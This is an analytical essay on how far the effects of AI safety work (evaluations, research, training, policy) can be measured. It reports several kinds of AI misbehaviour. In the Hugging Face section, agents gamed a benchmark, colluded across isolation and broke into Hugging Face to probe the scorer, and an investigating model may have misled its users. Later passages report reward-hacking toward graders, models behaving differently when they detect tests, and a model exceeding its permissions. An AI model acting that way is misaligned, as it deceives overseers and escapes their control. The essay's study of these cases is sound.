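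People in the field have practical reasons for working this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the leading models have moved on. Academic peer review also has problems, including overworked reviewers who hand the job to ChatGPT. Outsiders are not always better judges. Until recently most academics dismissed alignment as a fringe subject, though it is now popular in computer science departments.

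Shared standards may also reflect expertise. Surgeons judge other surgeons, and few patients would prefer to have laypeople do it. But surgeons learn which of their judgements were wrong when patients die or recover. AI safety researchers can learn from experiments whether a method works on today's models, so their agreement on technical questions is some evidence that they are right. They have had no comparable feedback on whether the method will prevent a catastrophe, so their agreement on that question may show only that they learned from the same people.

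Critics of the field's grantmakers say that funders rely too heavily on personal judgement when they apply those standards. They want funders to publish written criteria, score each application against them, and explain any exception. Without such a record, a funder cannot tell whether it chose a project because it would reduce risk or because it felt familiar. A grantmaker who used to be a researcher, for example, might favour research over political campaigning without realizing it. Some of these critics are rejected applicants, who know how little explanation a refusal can contain but also have a motive to think the decision was wrong.

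Some critics make a stronger claim about policy research. They argue that the field already has more good proposals than people to turn them into bills and persuade legislators, so another paper will change very little. This is easier to test than a claim about extinction. A researcher could take a sample of proposals and record how many reached a draft law, and whether campaigners had taken up the ones that did. The critics have not made that comparison. A defender could answer that campaigners need sound proposals to campaign for, and that an unused proposal may find a sponsor after the next election.

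Written criteria would make funders' decisions more consistent and easier to challenge, but would not help them identify which projects reduce the risk. They could also strengthen the selection that Wentworth describes. If a funder awarded points for papers or meetings per dollar, Bob would score well every year, while Alice would have nothing to report. Funders could add points for the importance of the problem, but then they would have to decide whether eliciting latent knowledge matters more than debate, which experts disagree about.

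## The view that an unverifiable effect is not a missing effect

Experts disagree about which research would reduce the risk from AI, so a critic can seldom be sure that a particular group's work is useless. A defender of AI safety groups can argue that there is no policy-practice gap if the groups do the work they promise, and that critics have no grounds to allege means-ends decoupling if nobody knows whether that work lowers existential risk. This argument does not depend on Haack and Schoeneborn's objection to the word "decoupling", because a defender could also use it against a critic who simply called the groups ineffective.

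### What a critic has to show

On the causal reading of means-ends decoupling, a critic has to show that the work failed, as several definitions in the literature require. Athanasopoulou and colleagues use the term for practices that "fail to realize" their intended goals. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* applies it to organizations that miss their goals despite investing substantial resources. Both works could cite actual failures, such as the mining partnership whose money ended up outside the region it was meant to help. Nobody has documented a comparable failure for an AI safety group and existential risk. Wentworth gave reasons to expect that most alignment research will fail, but this prediction is weaker evidence than a documented failure.

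Wijen's use of the terms also supports the defender. He claims that means-ends decoupling is especially common in opaque fields. If an unclear link between work and goal already counted as decoupling, that claim would be true by definition. He also suggests that opacity may explain why studies of sustainability standards were inconclusive, and he does not treat those results as proof that the standards failed.

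Wijen says that rules in highly opaque fields cannot fully achieve their goals. A critic could raise this as an objection, but few people would call a group's work pointless if it removed only a tenth of the risk from AI.

Nobody has shown that the groups reduce the risk either, however, so on the causal reading the verdict stays open.

On the evidential reading, every AI safety group has a gap if it must demonstrate an effect on existential risk itself. So does any organization that works against an event with few or no precedents. The label therefore does not separate useful groups from useless ones, and a funder learns nothing new about an AI safety group from hearing that it cannot demonstrate its final effect.

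In an article for practitioners, Wijen extends his argument to education, financial stability, health care, traffic safety and public service. Some of these fields have results that researchers can count. For example, a city that redesigns a dangerous junction can compare the number of accidents there before and after the change, and with the number at similar junctions it left alone. An organization that tries to prevent human extinction has no such series of cases to compare, because the event is so rare.

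If the critic asks only for proof of a nearer effect, such as a changed decision, the label distinguishes between groups. But a group that provided this proof would no longer have a gap, so the critic could not then condemn the whole field for failing to measure existential risk.

### What survival would prove

Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens probably won't settle the question, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why.

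Suppose a group lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.9%. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is then 80.1%, compared with 80% if the group did nothing. Seeing no catastrophe therefore favours "it helped" over "it did nothing" by a ratio of 1.00125. An observer who began with even odds would end up 50.03% confident that the group had helped.

A catastrophe would tell the observer little more. Its chance is 0.199 if the group helped and 0.200 if it did nothing, a ratio of 0.995, so the observer's confidence would fall to 49.87%. (If the catastrophe were extinction, there would be no observer.)

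The table shows what someone could learn from the survival of groups with other effects, again starting from even odds between the stated effect and no effect.

| Risk with the group's work, if 20% without it | Chance of no catastrophe | Ratio compared with no effect | Confidence in the stated effect after no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 0.801 | 1.00125 | 50.03% |
| 10% | 0.900 | 1.125 | 52.9% |
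| 0% | 1.000 | 1.25 | 55.6% |
| 20.1%, so the group did harm | 0.799 | 0.99875 | 49.97% |

Even if a group had removed the danger completely, survival would be only modest evidence that it had, because people would probably have survived anyway. A catastrophe would be more informative about large claims. It would refute the claim that a group had reduced the risk to zero, and would halve the odds that a group had cut it from 20% to 10%.

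For small effects, starting from a higher risk barely changes the result. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, thinks the odds of things going well are roughly even if humanity remains reckless about AI, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him. If a group lowered the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 49.9%, the ratio after survival would be 1.002 (50.1% divided by 50%).

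History happens only once. With the first set of numbers, even a researcher who could rerun it would need about 2.5 million worlds with the group and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The difference could still be well worth having, because with eight billion people alive, a fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of extinction would save eight million lives on average.

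The calculation doesn't show that any group has had such an effect. Survival would look much the same if the group had done nothing, so its supporters cannot cite survival as proof of success.

### Hits-based giving

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made a funder's version of this argument when it described its approach of "hits-based giving". It wanted to do as much good as possible on average and was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail, provided a success would be large enough. In its example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000.

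Open Philanthropy gave three reasons to expect this approach to favour risky projects. A few philanthropists had taken large risks with enormous results. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which is credited with saving over a billion lives. Foundations can also wait decades for a result, because they do not have to satisfy voters or make a profit. And venture capitalists expect a few big successes to pay for many failures.

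Open Philanthropy argued that a funder that demanded strong evidence in advance would mostly support ideas that others had already explored. It added that scientific research and attempts to influence policy are inherently hard to test in a way that predicts success. AI safety groups do a lot of both.

The grantmaker still holds this view under its new name, Coefficient Giving. It explained in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that it chose the name to signal its growing work with other donors. Its *Hits-Based Giving* repeats the example of the two grants and sets conditions for taking risks. Grantees should have clear goals and outputs that others can understand, and the funder turns down projects if it isn't sure what success would look like. Its staff consider the worst plausible result as well as the best, forecast each grant's odds of success, and later check those forecasts.

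This is a good answer to the view that a responsible funder must avoid projects that will probably fail, but it is weaker against the charge of means-ends decoupling in AI safety, because the successes it relies on eventually became visible. Farmers could weigh their harvests. Coefficient Giving cites David Baker, whose laboratory it began funding in 2017 and who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work on proteins. It also cites campaigns that won promises from more than 2,700 companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. A venture capitalist also finds out which companies made money. A funder that helped avert an AI catastrophe might never know which grant had done it, or whether any had.

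The failures that Coefficient Giving admits can also be observed, because deaths and budgets are on record. Its support for genetic methods of controlling malaria has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. It also reports that Congress and other bodies never authorized most of the pandemic preparedness funding its grantees sought after COVID-19.

The list of past successes may also mislead, since people remember the projects that worked. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, but replied that its examples came from a small pool, because each donor would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. That makes the examples less likely to be flukes, but it does not show how often such bets succeed.

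Basic research is only a partial comparison for AI safety. Nobody calls a chemistry department decoupled merely because its chemists cannot predict which experiments will lead to a medicine. Coefficient Giving says many of the scientific projects it funds finish without materially advancing their field, and it accepts this in order to find the few that do. But science as a whole has produced medicines and machines that justify paying for the failures, while AI safety has no such record for its final goal.

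The prevention of nuclear war is a closer comparison. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 podcast from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky discussed whether a small hostile force could destroy a civilization with far more resources. He named biological and nuclear weapons as possible but only theoretical examples, because neither has yet done so. For the same reason, nobody can count the nuclear wars that a treaty or a negotiator prevented. A treaty's supporters can still show that governments dismantled weapons or admitted inspectors. Most people would accept that as a reason to continue the work, though it does not prove that the treaty prevented a war.

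### Whether the argument would excuse anything

A group should not be immune from criticism just because nobody can disprove its claimed effect. A nonprofit could publish a monthly horoscope for every large AI model and claim that this lowers existential risk, and nobody could disprove that claim by waiting to see whether humanity survives.

The defender can answer this objection, because the final outcome is not the only evidence about a project. An evaluation report could make an AI system safer, for instance by prompting a developer to add a safeguard, while there is no known way for a horoscope to do so. The defender claims only that critics should not infer failure from a missing measurement, so critics can still use everything else they know about a project.

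Coefficient Giving's conditions exclude the astrologers less firmly than they might seem to. Twelve horoscopes a year is a clear output, and anyone can describe what success would mean. Only the funder's judgement that the method has no realistic chance of working rules the project out. That judgement is easy to make about horoscopes but hard to make about the research that Wentworth and his opponents argue about, because every project there has a plausible account of how it could work.

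Large stakes make the problem worse. In the funder's example, $1 million is well spent if it prevents 500 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the same sum would then be well spent if it lowered the chance of extinction by one in 16 million. A funder that also counted future generations would accept an even smaller reduction. Nobody can tell an effect of that size from zero, so almost any project with a plausible story would meet this standard.

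Coefficient Giving offers a partial defence. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer less risky projects even when a risky one looks better on paper. A funder can also compare projects with each other instead of asking whether each one meets such a low threshold. If two projects cost the same and one has a much more convincing route to a safer AI system, the funder can choose that one without knowing either project's true effect.

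In a 2016 essay, Open Philanthropy predicted that outsiders would often see the best grants as overconfident bets from an intellectual bubble, since an idea that everyone liked would already have funding. This may be true, but a funder that expects good grants to attract criticism will find it hard to learn from criticism of bad ones. Open Philanthropy saw this danger and said its staff should seek out the best counter-arguments. It also thought it would be a bad sign if no experienced person agreed with a grant. These precautions do not remove the problem, and the second is easy to satisfy in a field where funders and experts often know each other.

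The objection therefore defeats only a careless use of the argument. A group cannot defend its work just by pointing out that nobody has proved it useless. It needs to explain how the work would reduce the risk and why each step is likely enough to justify the cost.

### When safety work does harm

Work meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe could also increase it, and the final outcome would not reveal that either. If one group lowers the risk from 20% to 19.9% and another raises it to 20.1%, survival is only 1.0025 times as likely with the first group's work as with the second's.

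People in the field quote Karnofsky on this point. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), an online post co-written by Luc Brinkman of Lens Academy, opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote says this is a paraphrase and quotes the podcast passage.

Karnofsky said something slightly different. The host, Rob Wiblin, asked whether people working on well-defined AI projects could be reasonably confident of doing good. He contrasted a 60% chance of a positive effect and a 40% chance of a neutral or harmful one with "a sort of 51/49 situation". Karnofsky replied that he tended to think the odds were "worse than 51/49", and that they would approach 50% as people learned of more considerations. He also said he had to live with the possibility that his own impact would turn out negative.

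The paraphrase is broadly accurate but makes the remark sound more exact and more personal than it was. Wiblin's 40% included work that had no effect, so the 49% in his second pair of numbers may not refer only to harm. Karnofsky was mostly describing the position of anyone who chooses a project in the field, and he did not claim to have calculated the odds for his own work. He was also judging projects by their effects on the very long-run future, and he agreed that 60/40 was more reasonable for someone with a smaller aim. He works at an AI company, so his doubts about his own impact are not direct evidence about independent nonprofits.

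His examples of possible harm do apply to nonprofits. A new method for detecting whether an AI system is scheming might draw people away from another method that would have worked. It might work just well enough to give developers a false sense of safety. It might also help a small group control powerful AI systems and seize power. On a smaller scale, a researcher could do excellent work and annoy the one official whose support mattered.

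Safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. This is a common worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it, and it made chatbots much more attractive to customers. People have the same worry about funding, as in the dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

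Karnofsky still calls AI safety a great cause to work in, and he thinks the field as a whole has better odds of helping than any one person in it. As an illustration, if each project independently had a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm, the chance that helpful projects outnumber harmful ones would be about 58% with 101 projects and about 98% with 10,001.

This reasoning holds only if the projects are largely independent. If they all share a mistaken assumption about how AI will develop, adding more of them adds to the harm. So if the field's funders and researchers think too much alike, as critics complain, its size may not protect it.

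Expected values also don't help much when the odds are this close. If a project is equally likely to raise or lower the risk by a given amount, its expected effect is zero. If the odds are 51% to 49% in its favour, the expected effect is a reduction of 2% of that amount, and if they are 49% to 51%, it is an increase of the same size. To know whether to fund the project, a donor would have to estimate the odds to within about one percentage point, which nobody can do for the distant future.

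Karnofsky gives the defender a partial answer by pointing out that mosquito nets would also have nearly even odds of doing good if people judged them by their effects on all future generations. Much of the uncertainty comes from the scale of the question, and charities that distribute nets avoid it by asking whether fewer children die of malaria. But Karnofsky also thinks the causes differ, because almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die, whereas people who worry about AI often want opposite things. Some want fewer companies to build powerful AI so that it is easier to control, and others want more companies to build it so that no one gains too much power. A policy that reduces one danger can worsen the other.

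An unverifiable effect may still be real, but it could be harmful, so that possibility is less reassuring. On the causal reading, work that raises the risk has a means-ends gap, so someone who puts the odds of harm close to 50/50 should think it quite likely that a given project has one. The lack of proof is a reason not to accuse a particular group, but it doesn't justify assuming that the group is doing good.

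### Ignorance that a group could cure

The defender's argument is weakest when a group uses doubt about whether its work reduces existential risk as an excuse for not checking the effects it could measure. A nonprofit can find out whether developers read its reports, whether they changed anything as a result, and whether a new safeguard works on the models it was built for.

These nearer effects can be far more informative than the final outcome. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an observer is 50% confident that the reports are useful. The chance that a developer will change a decision because of them within two years is 60% if they are useful and 10% if they are useless, since a company may also make changes that do no good. Seeing such a change would raise the observer's confidence to 86%, and seeing none would lower it to 31%. In the earlier calculation, learning that humanity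 had survived changed the observer's confidence by 0.03 percentage points.

The 60% and 10% are judgements about what leads to safety, and people who disagree about which problems are decisive will choose different figures. A report could also make a decision worse, for instance if a company replaces a strict test with a weaker one that the report recommended. Still, if reports were meant to reduce risk by changing developers' decisions and changed none, they did not reduce it that way. How often AI safety work has such intermediate effects is a separate, factual question.

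Some ignorance about nearer effects is also excusable. A company may not say why it postponed a release, and a group of five people cannot spend half its time interviewing readers. Some theoretical work may take ten years before anyone can use it. A funder can allow for this by asking, when it makes the grant, what the group expects to show and by when. Coefficient Giving's practice of checking its forecasts could serve this purpose in AI safety, but only if the forecasts concern observable events.

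## How far the effects of AI safety work can be traced

Evaluations are the easiest kind of AI safety work to trace, because most of the steps leave documents. A group tests a model and reports its findings. The developer reads the report and may repair a safeguard or postpone a release. If the findings are right and the response is sound, the risk falls. Outsiders can often check every step except the last, the reduction in risk. Technical research, training and policy work also involve several steps, and outsiders lose track of each kind of work at a different point.

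### The dispute over outside evaluations

Some critics within the field argued in 2026 that evaluations fail at the point where a developer decides whether to act on the results. They knew of no company that had been forced to withhold, postpone or restrict a model because of an outside evaluation. In their view, a test result matters only if a law obliges someone to act on it. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, had assumed in its published plan that laws would require outside audits and a response to alarming results. The critics said that no such law existed, and that evaluations had drawn money and attention away from campaigning for one.

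The critics also complained that evaluations shift the burden of proof. They argued that if experts cannot rule out that a technology will kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it is safe, whereas evaluators let the work go on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. They doubted the evaluators' independence too, since companies can withdraw access to their models and staff move between evaluators and companies. METR's chief executive had conceded in an interview that its early tests did not provide meaningful oversight, partly because METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no formal authority to alert anyone.

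Defenders answered that laws on AI do exist, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They added that legislators can hardly require audits that nobody knows how to do. If competent evaluators already work with companies voluntarily, a law only has to make the arrangement compulsory. The defenders compared this with American drug regulation in 1962, when the Food and Drug Administration gained the power to demand proof that a drug was safe and effective before it went on sale. Public outcry over a disaster led to that change, but it also built on earlier laws.

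This reply puts most of the benefit in the future, so the critics could still be right about the past. If it is correct, existing evaluators will provide outside scrutiny when a crisis or a law creates demand for it. Illinois's audit law, SB 315, is evidence that this demand is arriving, and it weakens the critics' claim that evaluators were preparing for rules that did not exist. Whether such audits will constrain companies depends on what a company has to do after a bad result.

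### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The next day it reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate this one, together with Redwood Research.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending six days at OpenAI and reviewing about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on a benchmark in which an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs could not be broken in the prescribed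 way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked.

Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI's own report drew partly on their investigation, but it is much less clear what OpenAI changed because of the findings. The agreement covered seven questions about what the agents had done and why. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing a repeat, so the investigators could not judge whether the repairs would work. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

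The investigators acknowledged limits to how far their findings could be trusted. They had far too much material to read, so they searched it with agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. Sol was one of the models in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also could not question the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. OpenAI did not pay them for the work.

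The episode fits the defenders' prediction fairly well. When OpenAI needed outside investigators, two nonprofits could provide them immediately, and six of the seven agreed questions closely resembled ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The resemblance shows that OpenAI accepted questions much like those an outside group wanted to ask. It does not prove that the proposal persuaded OpenAI, because the agreement came only a day later and the two sides had probably been negotiating already. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

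METR's capacity has also grown. In mid-August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, partly to investigate incidents.

The episode reflects less well on the evaluators' earlier work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concedes that testing a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, such tests were the usual kind of outside evaluation. Apollo concluded that evaluators need more access, which is in its own interest, but its concession is more credible because it counts against Apollo's own past methods.

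### From pledges to access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), his promise came after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field. METR and Redwood had supplied some of those details, and OpenAI had published others. The outside report may therefore have contributed to the pledges, but the companies might well have made them without it.

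Evaluators then tried to influence the terms. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared on 18 September. It asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their methods and the nature of their access. It also asked that they have no other significant business with the company and accept no reward that depends on what they find.

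Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets much of this. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The Italian site Punto Informatico describes the terms in *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal matters and details of how the models are built. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to redact information in predefined categories.

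Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture fits the letter less well. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different tasks and terms:

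- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
- Transluce, a research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
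- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal workings during training.

OpenAI gives assessors less access than its employees have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which of its staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the radio reporters that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

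Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI presented it as support for a different, weaker promise, the White House accord that AI companies signed in September. By the test applied earlier to broken promises, this is a plausible policy-practice gap, because the record falls short of a specific pledge. It is too early to call the gap lasting, since OpenAI describes the programme as a first phase. Any gap would be OpenAI's, since METR and Apollo can carry out the assessments they promised even if the terms are poor.

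A better check on the evaluators is whether they tell readers what they could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo obtained the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

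Access also does not guarantee influence on decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Apollo's own work at OpenAI will run into 2027, so any effect on such decisions is still to come.

### Decisions that followed from tests

In the clearest, though modest, case of a developer acting on an outside test, METR (2026) tested how well Anthropic monitors its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model concerned.

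In September 2026 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. OpenAI based the decision on internal tests in which the model had not reliably kept to what it had permission to do. The case shows that a company may hold back a release because of test results even where no law requires it. But the tests were OpenAI's own, so this is not the example that critics of outside evaluation say is missing.

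Outside evaluators may have made such tests normal, or OpenAI may have become more cautious after the Hugging Face investigation. To support either explanation, someone would need a record of the decision, such as a memo that cites an outside finding or an account from a person who took part.

The critics are therefore right that no outside evaluation stopped a release in these events. But the evaluations did have some effect, since Anthropic repaired weaknesses that METR had found. Anthropic might have found the same weaknesses later, in which case METR's contribution was to get them fixed sooner.

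The effect of the repairs on existential risk has to be inferred. Better monitoring makes it more likely that someone will notice a misbehaving agent. That helps if the company responds and the agent does not misbehave in ways the monitoring still misses.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Technical research takes more steps than evaluation to affect safety. Researchers develop a method, show that it improves a model on some measure of safety, and publish it. A developer then has to adopt the method, and it has to keep working on later models. If the measure does not track safety, the method may not make models safer even if developers adopt it.

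*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the benchmarks researchers used to measure safety mostly measured how capable a model was in general. Most of the lead researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism came from inside the field. If the benchmarks did mostly measure general capability, a company could train a larger model and present the rise in its safety scores as safety research, which the paper called "safetywashing".

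They first needed a single number for each model's general ability. They collected language models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

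They then used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the set of weights for which the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to one, since otherwise larger weights would always give larger differences.) If B(i, j) is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and w(j) is the weight of that benchmark, the capability score of model i is:

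B(i, 1) × w(1) + B(i, 2) × w(2) + … + B(i, 12) × w(12)

This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the 26 chat models in the study, which suggests that a model good at one task tended to be good at the others. Mixtral 8x22B, for example, scored 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

In the last step, Ren and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark. This measure depends only on the order of the models. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4 on safety, the correlation is 80%. Identical orders would give 100%, and a reversed order −100%. The researchers arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer, and treated correlations below 40% as low.

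| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
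| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and four of the safety benchmarks in the table correlated with general ability at least that strongly. Correlations with training compute were similar. The correlation for TruthfulQA was 83.1%, so a developer could expect a better truthfulness score simply by using more compute.

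Small differences in design changed the correlation greatly. A benchmark for social bias had a correlation of −37.3% in the version whose questions leave the answer open, and 76.8% in a companion version whose questions settle the answer. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported the companion version as a measure of safety, although the benchmark's creators had presented it as a point of comparison.

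A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability, since a model that gives fewer false answers may be safer because it is more capable. But if TruthfulQA scores would have risen anyway as models grew, the rise does not show that safety research achieved anything. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, because, as the researchers point out, a bad test can be unrelated to everything.

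Comparisons between models can also show only so much about a method. Ren and colleagues give an example from calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, correlates almost perfectly with accuracy across different models (95.5% for language models). It can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because the model's general ability stays about the same. The criticism therefore applies much less to a safety researcher who compares a treated model with an untreated copy than to a company that compares this year's model with last year's.

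The figures describe older models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and newer models and benchmarks could give different results. The negative figures fit a more recent finding from a different kind of study. Apollo and OpenAI jointly found that, as reinforcement learning continued, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over what users had told them to do. They also found that a model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. This is another problem for benchmarks, because a good score may reflect only how the model behaves when it recognizes a test.

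### Methods that developers take up

OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, is a current example of a safety method making its way into a developer's work. The agreement lets researchers use Goodfire's software to monitor training runs and look for the causes of unwanted behaviour. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them.

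Research on models' inner workings led to a tool, which in turn led to an agreement to use it on unreleased models. So far, the effects can't be traced any further. The announcement does not show that the tool has caught a fault that other checks missed, or that OpenAI has changed a model because of it.

Goodfire is also a company, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A method worth that much to a developer has commercial uses, so it might have reached OpenAI without help from people worried about extinction. Sceptics make the same point about interpretability in general, arguing that customers do not want a product nobody can explain.

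Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI belongs with evaluations, even though it produced a research paper. OpenAI had designed training to stop its models from scheming, and Apollo tested how well the training worked.

The argument over Redwood Research shows how hard it is to establish what would have happened without a nonprofit's work. Defenders credit Redwood with pioneering "AI control", methods to limit the damage a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Doubters reply that any company trying to sell a reliable product would have worked on this anyway. A researcher could check when each developer began using such methods and whether its engineers cited Redwood or had worked with it. If developers with no ties to Redwood adopted similar methods just as early, the doubters would have the better case.

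### Where trainees go

Training is supposed to reduce risk by teaching newcomers to do research, so that they can find jobs in AI safety and do useful work there. A programme such as MATS can trace these effects as far as employment without much difficulty, by looking up its graduates' jobs and checking whether they are still in the field some years later.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 of a programme's 100 graduates have jobs in AI safety two years later. Some of them would probably have found such jobs anyway, because the programme chose people who already wanted them and seemed able to get them. If 60 of every 100 equally promising applicants whom it turned away also found jobs in the field, the programme's effect was about 20 careers for every 100 places.

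Even that estimate may be too high. If employers had a fixed number of vacancies, the 20 extra graduates took jobs that other candidates would have filled, and the field gained only the difference in quality between them. If employers had been leaving posts empty because they could not find suitable people, the field gained closer to 20 people. To find out which is the case, someone would have to ask the employers whom they would have hired instead.

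A programme could measure its effect on careers by filling its last places at random from the applicants close to the cut-off, then comparing those admitted with those turned away a few years later. Because programmes are small, organizers would have to combine several rounds. With 50 people in each group, a true difference between rates of 80% and 60% would be statistically significant only about 60% of the time. Organizers would also have to accept that a few places might go to slightly weaker applicants.

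The kind of job a graduate takes also matters, and people disagree about how to count it. Critics of evaluations mention that two of Apollo's founders left for Goodfire, which they say uses interpretability to make AI more capable. Others in the same discussion called this description unfair because it covers only part of what Goodfire does. A graduate who went to work there would therefore be counted as a success for AI safety or as a researcher lost to AI development, depending on the observer.

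Placement figures also don't measure what someone does at work. A graduate may spend years on a problem chosen because it yields papers, a danger that critics of the field have described. To trace its effects further, a programme would need to follow the research of a sample of former participants from publication to use by a developer, as described above.

### Who gets credit for a law

Policy work has the opposite problem to training. The result is public and often important, but many people contribute to it. A group publishes a proposal, a legislator puts some of it into a bill, the legislature passes the bill, and companies have to comply. The law reduces risk only if compliance makes their systems safer.

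Illinois's SB 315 is a matter of record, but attributing it to a particular group is difficult. Doing so would require evidence such as an earlier draft by that group with the same provisions, a statement by the bill's sponsor about where they came from, or an amendment that followed the group's testimony. The match between METR's proposed questions and those in its agreement with OpenAI is evidence of this kind, although it concerns a private contract.

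Defenders of evaluators have said that evaluators' work often helped to get AI laws passed and taken seriously, but they offered this as their understanding of events and cited no drafts or testimony. They also argue more generally that a legislature can require audits more easily once auditors exist. This is plausible for a law such as SB 315, but it supports crediting evaluators as a group, not any one of them. Nonprofits are also not the only source of auditors, since Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

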